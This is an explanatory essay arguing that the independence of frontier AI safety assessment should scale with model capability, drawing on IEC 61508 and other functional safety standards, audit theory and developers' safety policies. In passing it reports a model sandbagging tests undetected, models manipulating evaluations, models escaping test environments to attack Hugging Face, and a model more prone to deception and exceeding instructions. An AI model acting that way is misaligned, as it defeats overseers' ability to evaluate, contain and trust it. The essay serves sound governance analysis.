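# Matching the independence of safety assessment to the capability of frontier AI

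## Capability tiers and the functional safety precedent

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable in existence. The companies that build these models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, mostly decide for themselves whether a model is safe enough to use or sell. Some older industries require independent assessment. Engineers who design an emergency shutdown system for a chemical plant, for example, follow functional safety standards. The best known of these, IEC 61508, requires assessors to be more independent of the system's designers as the stakes rise, from a different person at the lowest level to a different organisation at the highest.

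Applied to frontier AI, the same principle would let the developer's own reviewers assess weaker models and give a safety team the power to block stronger ones. Models above that level would need accredited outside auditors, and the most capable would need a government licence. The case for this scheme rests on the similarity between AI companies' capability tiers and the safety integrity levels used in functional safety.

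### Capability tiers

A capability tier is a range of AI capability, usually marked by a threshold, that triggers stronger precautions. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and lists capability thresholds first among their shared features.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) sets four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the threshold for known weapons if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon with serious potential for catastrophe. It crosses the threshold for novel weapons if it can stand in for the world-leading specialists, perhaps hundreds of people, whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. The third threshold covers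 AI systems with enough access and autonomy that they could plausibly carry out sabotage leading to a later global catastrophe. The fourth covers automated research and is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation.

Crossing a threshold mostly commits Anthropic to safeguards. For known weapons, these include classifiers that block dangerous requests, access controls for trusted users, bug bounties and protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Earlier editions of the policy grouped such measures into numbered AI Safety Levels. Anthropic now considers a fixed list too rigid for future models and prefers to specify what a developer should be able to argue, such as that using or stealing the model will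 not make small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. These are recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic separates from its own plans and says it cannot commit to unilaterally.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. High capabilities significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Critical capabilities open a new route to such harm, with no ready precedent. In biology, a High model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. A Critical model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the engineering of a biological threat without human intervention.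 High capability requires strong safeguards before release and security controls during development. Critical capability requires safeguards during development too, and OpenAI committed to halting further development until it had specified what safeguards would be sufficient.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) defines critical capability levels (CCLs) as the minimal capabilities a model needs to cause severe harm along a foreseeable path. They cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and machine-learning research. Version 3.1 also added tracked capability levels, which are lower and mark significant rather than severe risks. The company runs "early warning" tests with alert thresholds below each CCL so that it has time to prepare. If a model reaches a CCL, staff must apply security and deployment mitigations and assess the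 remaining risk using a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

These tiers do not form a common scale, as the thresholds for automated research show. One way to reach OpenAI's Critical level is to achieve a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. Anthropic's threshold requires only a doubling of the pace, but it uses a different baseline and adds a condition about what causes the speedup. Anthropic revised the wording in April and July 2026 and concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

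The developer usually decides whether a model has reached a tier. At Anthropic, internal experts draft the risk assessment, and the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final determination. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on a comparison with the risk from competitors' models. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, which senior leadership may accept or reject. A board committee oversees the decisions. Outsiders can take part at several points as testers or advisers. Anthropic must obtain an outside review of all or part of its risk report if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. It must obtain an outside review of the whole report if the report covers models that Anthropic has determined are past the automated-research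 threshold and the public version omits important information.

OpenAI's handling of its model Astra in the summer of 2026 tested such an arrangement. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework was then more than a year old, though OpenAI (2026) had called it the foundation of its approach in May. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that fell short of new security requirements and continued the rest. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) described a two-week pause in some training and promised a revision of the framework. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were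 sufficient for release. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, alongside its *Safety overview* (2026).

OpenAI wrote the threshold, found that its model had crossed it, drew up the required safeguards and judged them adequate, all within four weeks of the first announcement. That isn't evidence of bad faith. The company delayed its own product and published commercially unhelpful findings, including that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating reasoning. The Michael Dukakis Institute, a policy institute, credited OpenAI with disclosing "unusually well" but objected that the company sets the "Critical" threshold on its own scale and does the assessing itself. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on Google's policy, welcomed the new lower tier but found a similar dependence on internal judgment.

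### Safety integrity levels and the independence table

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on active systems, such as sensors, controllers and valves, to detect a dangerous condition and respond to it. In *Functional Safety*, a textbook chapter from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, Lundteigen (2026) writes that the field developed out of concerns about software. Before the 1980s, simple relays carried out the logic. When programmable controllers arrived, many engineers doubted that they should be used for safety because software was harder to verify, its faults could stay hidden for a long time, and an update could introduce new ones. IEC 61508, first published in 1998, set out general principles for using such technology safely.

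Its central device is the safety integrity level, or SIL, one of four grades of how reliably a safety function must work. Engineers derive the grade from a risk analysis. Suppose that pressure in a vessel would reach a dangerous level once in ten years without protection, and that the operator can tolerate a rupture no more than once in 5,000 years. The shutdown function may then fail on at most one demand in 500 (5,000 / 10), a probability of 0.002. This makes it a SIL 2 function, since SIL 2 covers failure probabilities from 0.001 up to 0.01. Each level is ten times stricter than the one below, so SIL 4 covers probabilities from 0.00001 up to 0.0001. For functions that work continuously, engineers count dangerous failures per hour instead.

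Calculations like this work well for worn valves and failed sensors but poorly for mistakes in a specification or program. Lundteigen calls these mistakes systematic faults and notes that reliability figures cannot always include them. The standard therefore also prescribes working methods, which become more demanding as the SIL rises. For example, it strongly recommends static analysis, an automated check of source code, at SIL 3 and 4 but makes no recommendation about it at SIL 1 or 2.

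Another defence is the functional safety assessment, an independent review of whether a project has met the standard's requirements. The assessors sample the main documents, question the staff and report what they find. IEC 61508-1, the part of the standard with the general requirements, sets the minimum independence of these assessors in two tables in its 2010 edition. One goes by SIL and applies while engineers specify and build the safety system. The other goes by the consequence of an accident and applies to most of the rest of the system's life, including the original hazard analysis, installation, operation and later modification. The two match row for row:

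| SIL of the function | Consequence of an accident | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Minor injury | Independent person |
| SIL 2 | Serious permanent injury, or one death | Independent person or independent department |
| SIL 3 | Several deaths | Independent department or independent organisation |
| SIL 4 | Very many deaths | Independent organisation |

At SIL 3 the standard classes an independent person as insufficient, and at SIL 4 it classes an independent department as insufficient too. An independent person is, roughly, someone who has no part in the work under review and no direct responsibility for it. An independent department or organisation must, as a whole, be separate from the work in the same sense. These are minimums, and a company that goes below them must explain why in detail.

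Two rows allow a choice of assessor, which depends on the project's circumstances. Four factors favour the more independent assessor: little previous experience with a similar design, greater complexity, a more novel design and more novel technology. A company that has built the same SIL 3 shutdown system twenty times can make a good case for using another department, but one trying an unfamiliar architecture should use another organisation.

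A note to the same clause makes the top level less strict than a third-party audit. A company may be able to use an internal organisation that is skilled in risk assessment as the "independent organisation", provided it is separate, in management and other resources, from those responsible for the main development. On this reading, Google could reach the highest level in the table by having a separately managed unit of its own assess a Google DeepMind model, if the unit had the skill. Under the same note, a small firm with nobody suitable may have to hire outsiders even where the table requires only an independent person or department.

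### Cars, aircraft and process plants

Related standards also vary independence with risk, although they don't all go as far.

ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, grades hazards by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D. The 2018 edition does not require a functional safety assessment at A. At B it recommends one by someone other than the people who did the work. At C the assessor must come from a different team and have a different immediate superior. At D the assessor must be independent of the responsible department in management, resources and authority over release, but can still come from another department of the same carmaker.

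DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software, sets independence requirements for individual tasks. For checking work, independence generally means that someone other than the author does the checking. Software whose failure could be catastrophic is Level A, and its developers must meet 71 objectives, 30 of them with independence. At Level D, where a failure would have only minor effects, they must meet 26 objectives, 2 of them with independence. Developers also need the aviation authority's approval.

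IEC 61511 is the process industry's version of IEC 61508, written for plant owners and the firms that integrate their systems. It requires at least one senior competent person on the assessment team who was not involved in the project's design, whatever the SIL. The standard also sets when assessments must happen. Lundteigen describes five possible assessments, of which the one before start-up and the periodic ones during operation are mandatory. An outside company often does the assessment, which exceeds the minimum requirement. One or two people spend a few days preparing and another day or two on the visit and interviews, which is a small amount of work by the standards of AI evaluation.

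These standards are good evidence that engineers in several industries think scrutiny should become more independent as the danger grows, but weaker evidence that the most dangerous systems need an assessor from outside the company. Only IEC 61508 comes close to requiring one, and its note allows exceptions.

### Where the analogy holds and where it strains

The argument for applying the functional safety precedent to AI needs four premises. People who built a system, or who depend on those who did, are prone to miss or excuse its faults. A missed fault matters more in a system that can do more harm. Outside assessment requires enough money, time and disclosure that demanding it for every system would be wasteful. A model's capability tier is a fair measure of the harm it could do. If all four are true, higher tiers should require assessors who are more independent of the developer.

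The long use of IEC 61508 in practice supports the premises about bias, stakes and cost. But its table is based on a committee's judgment, not on measurements of how much less often systems fail when outsiders have assessed them.

The comparison with functional safety is weakest in its premise about capability tiers. A SIL is a requirement on protective equipment. It specifies how much risk reduction engineers need from one defined function, such as closing a valve when pressure passes a limit. A capability tier describes the hazard, meaning what a whole model can do across uses nobody has listed. Engineers choose the SIL before they design the function, whereas developers often discover the tier during or after training, as OpenAI did with Astra.

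The consequence table grades harm directly, but applied literally it would barely distinguish between capability tiers. OpenAI tracks biological and cyber capabilities because they could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do comparable economic damage, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons refers to events at least as bad as COVID-19. Where the harm is mass death, the table's bottom row applies, which requires assessment by an independent organisation at both High and Critical.

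I think the comparison with SILs can still work, without any exotic assumption, if it is applied to a model's safeguards. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its models' own limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy. Once a model passes a capability threshold, those limitations no longer provide that confidence, and safety depends on refusals, classifiers, monitoring and security. These safeguards are the nearest thing an AI system has to a shutdown function. At a higher tier they have to remove more risk, as a safety function does at a higher SIL, but nobody can yet put a credible number on the reduction required. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, treats rigorous safety cases as an aspiration and attributes the difficulty of matching aviation or nuclear power to the complexity that emerges at each new level of capability.

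Functional safety also subjects the classification to assessment. The consequence table covers the hazard analysis that determines the SIL, and Lundteigen notes that a first assessment typically follows soon after engineers allocate the SILs. In AI, the developer usually assigns the tier. If an independence ladder relied on that tier, a developer who underrated a model would also avoid the stricter assessor.

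Another difference is that all three AI companies let the state of the market influence their decisions to some extent, whereas the SIL of a shutdown function does not fall because a neighbouring plant's is lower. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them, provided it says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival and does not meaningfully increase overall risk. Google DeepMind considers what other public models can do and how well their makers protect them.

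Unlike a valve, an AI model may change its behaviour when it is tested. Anthropic warns that AI may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate testing, and when OpenAI's testers pushed Astra to underperform on purpose, it could do so without detection. Safeguards against misuse also face attackers who adapt to them. A pass result is therefore weaker evidence of later safety than it would be for a relief valve, whoever signs it.

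Still, if the logic of IEC 61508 is sound, some of these difficulties are reasons for more independence. Inexperience, complexity and novelty move a SIL 3 project towards assessment by an outside organisation, and all three apply to a new frontier model. But the precedent can't be used to set the boundaries, because no calculation converts "High" or a CCL into a SIL. It also grades only who assesses a system. A power to block release or a government licence concerns who decides, so it has to be based on other precedents.

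"Independence ladder" is a descriptive label for the resulting scheme, and not an established standard. It has four rungs:

- **Internal review:** employees who did not build the system, but answer to the same company, assess it.
- **Veto power:** a safety function can stop training, internal use or release, and executives cannot override it by ordinary decision.
- **Third-party audit:** an accredited outside body with access to non-public information verifies the developer's safety claims and practices.
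- **Licensing:** the law forbids an activity until a public authority permits it.

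## What makes an assessment independent

An assessment is independent of a person or group to the degree that neither their interests nor their assumptions determine its result. An executive who wants a release can pressure a reviewer, and a reviewer who thinks as the builders do will overlook what they overlooked, even if everyone is honest. The table in IEC 61508 addresses both problems with one scale of organisational distance, while IEEE 1012, a standard for checking software, treats them separately.

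### Technical, managerial and financial independence

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers defined three kinds of independence in the 2004 edition of that standard, IEEE (2005), since replaced by IEEE (2025).

Technical independence requires assessors who took no part in development. They form their own understanding of the problem and of how the system solves it, and use their own test tools where possible. If they must share a tool with the developers, they test it first, in case its errors hide errors in the software. Managerial independence requires an organisation separate from both the developers and the programme's managers to run the assessment. That organisation chooses what to examine, how and when, and submits its findings without needing the developers' approval. Financial independence requires someone outside the development organisation to control the budget,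 so that the developers cannot stop an inconvenient test by moving the money elsewhere.

The 2004 edition grades five common arrangements on each kind:

| Form | Who assesses | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | A separate organisation that reports to the main contractor | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
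| Integrated | A separate organisation that works side by side with the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Internal | The developer's own staff, preferably not the builders | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | The developer's own staff, who check that colleagues follow procedure | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

Organisations often have one kind of independence without another. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a chapter from a study of Space Shuttle software, describes a safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center that had managerial but not financial independence. It reported to the centre's director and not to the Shuttle programme, but got part of its money from that programme. The chapter also reports that separate assessors in the US Air Force found errors that would otherwise have been missed,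 but the further they were from the daily work, the longer their findings took to reach the developers.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes less distance, with outside evaluators working inside a developer. This resembles IEEE's integrated form more than its embedded one. The paper requires, at minimum, that the evaluators keep full editorial control, disclose and manage conflicts of interest, and avoid significant commercial ties or payments that depend on the result. Rotating the evaluators could stop them growing too close to the developer, but each newcomer then has to learn the developer's systems.

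### Independent of whom

The same assessor can be independent of one party and dependent on another, so the word means little until someone names the party.

A reviewer from a different team is independent of the people who built the model, but not necessarily of the company's executives. At OpenAI, for example, executives can overrule the Safety Advisory Group.

Assessors who don't work for a company can still have a financial interest in its success. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues note in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that many AI experts hold shares in AI companies. They would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company under audit and require the rest of the team to disclose theirs. They also want audit firms to avoid relying on one client for a material part of their revenue. Other fields typically set that limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees, which may be too strict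 for an industry with so few clients.

Rival firms share an interest in keeping safety requirements cheap. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies were planning in September 2026 to create a safety standards body without government oversight. Such a body might be independent of each company but still depend on the industry.

A state assessor has no stake in a developer's profits, but its government may want a national champion to succeed or an unfriendly company to suffer. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), assessors can manage financial conflicts through disclosure and recusal, but political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving several governments the power to appoint and remove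 board members of the body that oversees auditors.

### Competence, access, authority and transparency

Trust in an assessment depends on independence and four other properties, though people often use "independent" as shorthand for "trustworthy". An assessor can have any of the other four without being independent.

An assessor can be independent without being competent, that is, able to find faults. For example, a university group with no ties to OpenAI may know nothing about biological weapons. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose a way of grading independence in audits of AI agents, and warn that a badly designed audit with a high grade produces only "well-attested irrelevance".

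Access is what the assessor can see. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested whether models would sabotage safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk et al., 2026) reports that the institute could read the full chain of thought (a model's written reasoning) for Anthropic's models but not for GPT-5. That difference does not make the institute less independent of OpenAI than of Anthropic. But access does affect independence when the developer can threaten to withdraw it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) therefore requires freedom from undue influence by both the developer and whoever supplies the computing power and model access.

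Authority is the power to make something happen, such as delaying or stopping a release. An outside auditor who is free to write anything may lack this power, while a safety team on the company's payroll has it if it has a veto.

Transparency, meaning what the public can see, is separate from independence. A developer can publish a candid assessment of its own model, as OpenAI did with Astra, while an independent auditor's assessment can be confidential. But outsiders need some transparency to judge whether an assessor is independent, and Brundage and colleagues note that in some cases even the evaluators' identities are undisclosed.

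### When a second assessor helps

A second assessor is useful only for faults that the first one misses, so the value of adding one depends on whether the two make different mistakes. Let m₁ and m₂ be the chances that each assessor misses a fault, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. Then:

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

The chance of a double miss is m₁m₂ plus the covariance of the two misses, which equals their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. If the errors are uncorrelated, the covariance is zero and the chance is just m₁m₂.

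Suppose each assessor misses 20% of faults. The share that both miss is then 0.04 + 0.16ρ. If their errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), that share is 4%, so the second assessor catches four in five of the faults the first missed. If ρ = 0.5, the share is 12%, and the second assessor catches only two in five. If ρ = 1, the share is 20%, and the second assessor catches none of them.

A second assessor whose errors differ from the first's can catch more of the faults the first one missed than a more skilled assessor with similar errors. If the second assessor misses 40% of faults but its errors are uncorrelated with the first's, 8% of faults escape both, compared with 12% for a stronger second assessor whose errors correlate with the first's at ρ = 0.5.

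Working separately does not guarantee different errors, as Knight and Leveson found in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had students at two universities write 27 versions of an anti-missile program from the same specification, without discussing it with each other, and ran every version on a million test cases. Each version was right more than 99% of the time, but several versions failed on the same case substantially more often than they would have if their errors were uncorrelated, and eight failed together on some cases. The students also gave similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest, so some inputs are probably difficult for everyone.

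Assessors of frontier AI can also make the same mistakes for other reasons. If they run the same test suite, none will notice a danger the suite leaves out. If they trained in the same laboratories, they may share assumptions about which dangers are worth testing. If they use the same AI model to grade answers or search logs, they will all miss what it misses.

Switching to another company's model may not make an assessment much more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. The models were right 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as chance would predict. If two assessors each missed 20% of faults and their errors had a correlation of 0.56, 13% of faults would get past both.

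Evidence is mixed on whether models from the same provider are more correlated than models from different providers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that they are, whereas Hossain and colleagues found about the same correlation in both cases for frontier models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. These experiments compared answers to set questions, so the exact figures may not carry over to audits of companies.

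Agreement between assessors doesn't rule out a shared mistake. If their shared errors are consistent with one another, there is no contradiction to detect. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) demonstrates this limit for AI models.

Mixing different kinds of assessor looks more promising. Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier models with five weaker open-weight models. By their measure, this raised the panel's value from about 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. The philosophical paper *Value of Independence Between Experts* argues that no purely formal proof can show that more autonomous experts are more reliable, and that the benefit comes from the wider range of critical viewpoints they bring.

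### Detect, report, act

Finding a fault does not fix it. In financial auditing, one of the two most cited definitions of audit quality is DeAngelo's from 1981, as Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng explain in *Measuring Audit Quality*. DeAngelo defined it as the joint probability that auditors discover a breach and report it. AI safety needs another link in the chain, because a developer can read a damning report and release the model anyway:

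P(remedy) = P(detect) × P(report, if detected) × P(act, if reported)

The figures below are invented to show how the links combine.

| Arrangement | Detect | Report | Act | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal review that can only advise | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.36 |
| Outside auditor without stopping power | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.34 |
| Internal team with a veto | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.68 |

In this example, insiders detect more because they know the system. The outside auditor reports slightly more reliably and is a little harder to ignore, but not by enough to make up for the faults it misses. A veto nearly doubles the internal team's result, so authority matters more than distance from the company. Even an outside auditor who found and reported every fault would reach only 0.6 if the company ignored four reports in ten.

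Other figures would reverse the order. A veto gives executives a stronger motive to pressure reviewers, since an objection can now make them miss a release date. If that pressure halved the internal team's reporting rate to 0.45, its result would fall to 0.34, the same as the outside auditor's. The calculation also ignores false alarms, so a team that vetoed every release would appear to perform perfectly.

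Ghanem and Al-Bander combine similar links with error correlation in a model of audits of AI agents. They multiply the chance that an auditor catches a fault by the chance that it reports the fault, and count only faults that leave a record the auditor can examine. On the types of fault it handles worst, an outside firm that uses an AI model from the same family as the audited agent catches 9.9% of what the agent missed and reports 90% of that, for a total of 8.9%. An in-house team that uses different AI models and fixed, rule-based checks catches 85.9% on its own worst types and reports 60% of that, for a total of 51.6%.

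Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed these inputs rather than measuring them. Under a less generous assumption about its tools, the in-house team's total falls to 30.6%. That is still higher than the outside firm's total, because an auditor that shares the agent's blind spots has little to report, regardless of who employs it.

### One scale or several

Some assessors are hard to rank by independence. For example, an auditor paid by the developer may hope for repeat business, but has full access and can read internal risk assessments and interview staff. A state institute that can only query the model does not need the developer's money, so it is the safer choice if a fault is visible in ordinary use and the company would like to play it down. But the institute would not find a fault that shows only in internal records, so its freedom to report would not help.

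A state institute may also depend on other institutes. Adan and colleagues studied three joint testing exercises by an international network of AI safety institutes and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Neither Kenya's institute nor the EU AI Office controlled a whole evaluation. In a 2025 exercise, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks and translated test data but had no documented part in running the models. The EU AI Office ran tests that others had designed.

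A rival laboratory is also hard to classify. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, and temporarily eased some safeguards to do so, according to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* described a further plan for mutual testing. A rival is separately managed and has the skill and motive to find faults. But it also has a motive to exaggerate its findings or, when the testing is mutual, to be lenient in the hope of the same treatment. Because it builds similar systems by similar methods, it may also share the developer's blind spots.

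IEEE's five forms have the same difficulty. The classical form scores at least as well as every other form on all three kinds of independence, and the embedded form scores worst on all three. But the modified form loses some managerial independence, the integrated form loses some technical independence, and the table has no rule for deciding which loss is worse. This is a partial order, meaning that only some pairs can be ranked.

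Audits can be given a single grade, but it can rank a better-performing audit below a worse one. Ghanem and Al-Bander score audits from 0 to 3 on who controls the auditor, how few AI components the auditor shares with the audited system, and how hard the evidence is to falsify. The lowest score becomes the overall grade, since an adversary can attack the weakest point. Under their main assumptions, the in-house team described above, with a grade of 1, outperforms an audit that scores 2 on everything, by 51.6% to 45.8%. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore require auditors to publish all three scores beside the grade.

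Independence consists of several properties, and the ladder also mixes it with authority. Moving from internal review to veto power adds authority but no distance from the developer. A third-party audit adds that distance, but has less authority than a veto if the auditor can only advise. So the rungs are not in order if each one replaces the one before it.

Outside audits make more sense as an addition, with the developer keeping its internal review and the internal team's veto. Using the invented figures above, the internal team with a veto and the outside auditor would together get 79% of faults remedied if their failures were uncorrelated, compared with 68% for the internal team alone. The more their failures overlap, the smaller that gain.

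## Internal review and the power to block a release

Internal review and veto power both leave the safety judgment to the developer's employees. If those employees object to a release that an executive wants, they can only argue against it unless they have a veto, which lets them block it.

### Three lines of defence

Many banks and other large companies divide responsibility for risk among three groups, known as the three lines of defence. The first line is the managers and staff who run the business and so create its risks. The second is risk managers, compliance officers and similar specialists, who set rules for the business, advise it and challenge it. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the other two lines' controls work and reports to the board of directors so that the chief executive cannot filter its findings.

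Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, applied this scheme to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022). His *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) argues for the auditors in particular. A safety team tests whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, while an internal auditor checks whether the team tested the version that the company released, whether anyone changed the pass mark after seeing the scores, and whether the promised safeguards exist.

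Schuett points out that dangerous capabilities can appear unpredictably and go unnoticed, that models can spread quickly, and that developers have trouble preventing harm once a model is in use. The risks are also inherently hard to assess. A board therefore learns little from one reassuring test result. It needs someone other than the managers who designed the company's procedures to tell it whether those procedures would have caught a problem.

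Schuett concedes that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that it helps only if individual auditors can recognise a bad practice. Capture is the hardest of these problems to fix from inside the company, because executives usually influence the auditors' pay, promotion and access. Even a frank audit ends in a report to the board, and someone other than the auditors makes the decision about the model.

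A later paper, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), discusses what auditors should cover, what they may see, who should employ them and how often they should report. The last two questions are difficult for AI companies. Employees are the safest people to trust with secrets but depend most on the company, while an outside firm is more independent but creates another route for leaks. Deciding how often auditors should report is hard because frontier models change so fast, and an annual audit could have missed the whole four-week episode with Astra.

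Banks had such arrangements before the financial crisis of 2007–09. After the crisis, Arndorfer and Minto proposed a "four lines of defence model", which adds external auditors and supervisors, the two rungs of the independence ladder outside the company.

### Warnings inside OpenAI

The best reason to keep reviewers inside the company is that they can see more than outsiders can. Staff can examine unfinished versions of a model, versions without safeguards, training logs and unpublished tests. They also hear which checks colleagues skipped to meet a deadline. An outside tester usually gets a nearly finished model for a limited time.

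*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times report of 29 September 2026 carried by Business Standard, describes a case in which this advantage was wasted. Two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. They were worried about measuring how advanced the models were and keeping them secure. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures. Months after the warning, its models broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and other organisations.

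In a Chinese account of the same report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company was committed to security, took every report seriously and had internal channels for raising concerns. He added that it was improving its practices, recognised the need to move faster and had slowed some AI development. Employees, however, said that the company ignored repeated concerns or acted on them too slowly. They also said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily security decisions, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not deeply involved.

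The emails, which the reporters saw, establish that staff warned of a weakness months before the public learned of the danger, and that executives responded to the safety question by citing a release date. The claim that nothing changed afterwards comes from unnamed employees, although Pusateri's quoted remarks do not contradict it. Nobody has shown that better monitoring would have stopped the attack on Hugging Face.

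Access to the board did not solve the problem either. Reuters, in *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026), cites five people who said employees had taken security concerns to OpenAI's leaders and directors, starting before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Some came away believing that management cared more about keeping up with competitors.

Evidence from the same week supports the other side. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said its results on alignment tests were poor. Compared with earlier models, it was likelier to deceive and to go beyond its instructions in order to finish a task. Here internal review led OpenAI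 to cancel a product, apparently without a formal veto.

The two episodes may have ended differently because a bad test score is harder to dismiss than a complaint that testing is careless. Another possible reason is that by late September OpenAI had suffered a public scandal over runaway models, so releasing another doubtful one would have been more embarrassing than when the two employees wrote. Jackson, in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026), credits the company for the choice but objects that a private company should not be the one to make it. A narrower worry for anyone designing a veto is that the company's leaders remain free to reject good advice next time.

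### Who writes, who challenges and who decides

METR counts accountability, meaning internal and external oversight of whether a company follows its own policy, among the common elements of developers' safety policies. The arrangements look similar from a distance:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the assessment | Staff who test the model and its safeguards | Internal experts | Staff who test the model and prepare its safety case |
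| Who challenges it | Safety Advisory Group | Other staff, and outside reviewers in some cases | Internal safety councils |
| Who decides | Senior leadership | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Corporate governance bodies |

OpenAI's staff present their findings in two reports, one on what the model can do and another on its safeguards. The company's Safety Advisory Group reviews both. Its members are senior enough to question a colleague's findings, but some may also have a stake in the product.

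Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team looks for flaws in its colleagues' safety arguments. When the company wrote a trial report in 2025 on the risk that its models might sabotage their users or developers, the team wrote a separate review, and Anthropic published both. This is close to what the second line of defence should do. The team can embarrass colleagues who write a weak report, but it does not decide whether a model is released.

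The February 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's framework named the bodies that might approve a response when a model reached an alert threshold, including Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council and Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. A model that had reached a critical capability level could be generally released only after the appropriate body found its safety case adequate. This is stricter than a duty to consult. But the councils belong to the company that wants to sell the model, so their independence depends on who sits on them and who can replace the members.

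### What makes a veto real

An internal reviewer has a veto over a release if neither the chief executive nor a product head can override the reviewer's block alone in the normal course of business. The block can still be lifted, since a reviewer can be wrong, but lifting it has to be harder than ignoring advice.

Reviewers need more than a title to be able to block a release. The person who holds that power should report to someone outside product management, preferably the board, because a manager with a launch date has an obvious reason to hurry the review. That manager must not control the reviewers' budget either, because cuts to staff or computing time could undermine a review that the manager has no authority to overrule. If the chief executive can dismiss reviewers at will, they could lose their jobs for blocking a release. A fixed term, with removal only by the board and for stated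 reasons, gives them some protection.

The default matters as much. If a model is released unless someone objects, every delay in testing favours release, and the reviewers have to prove that the model is dangerous. Requiring a signature before release makes the product team show that it is safe. This works only if the reviewers themselves must sign, because an executive who can sign on their behalf can release the model without their agreement.

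Any override should leave a written record that names who ordered it and gives the reviewers' objection and the reasons for overruling it. The record should reach the board before the model leaves the company, while directors can still act on it. This stops executives from claiming later that nobody warned them, though it doesn't prevent a bad decision.

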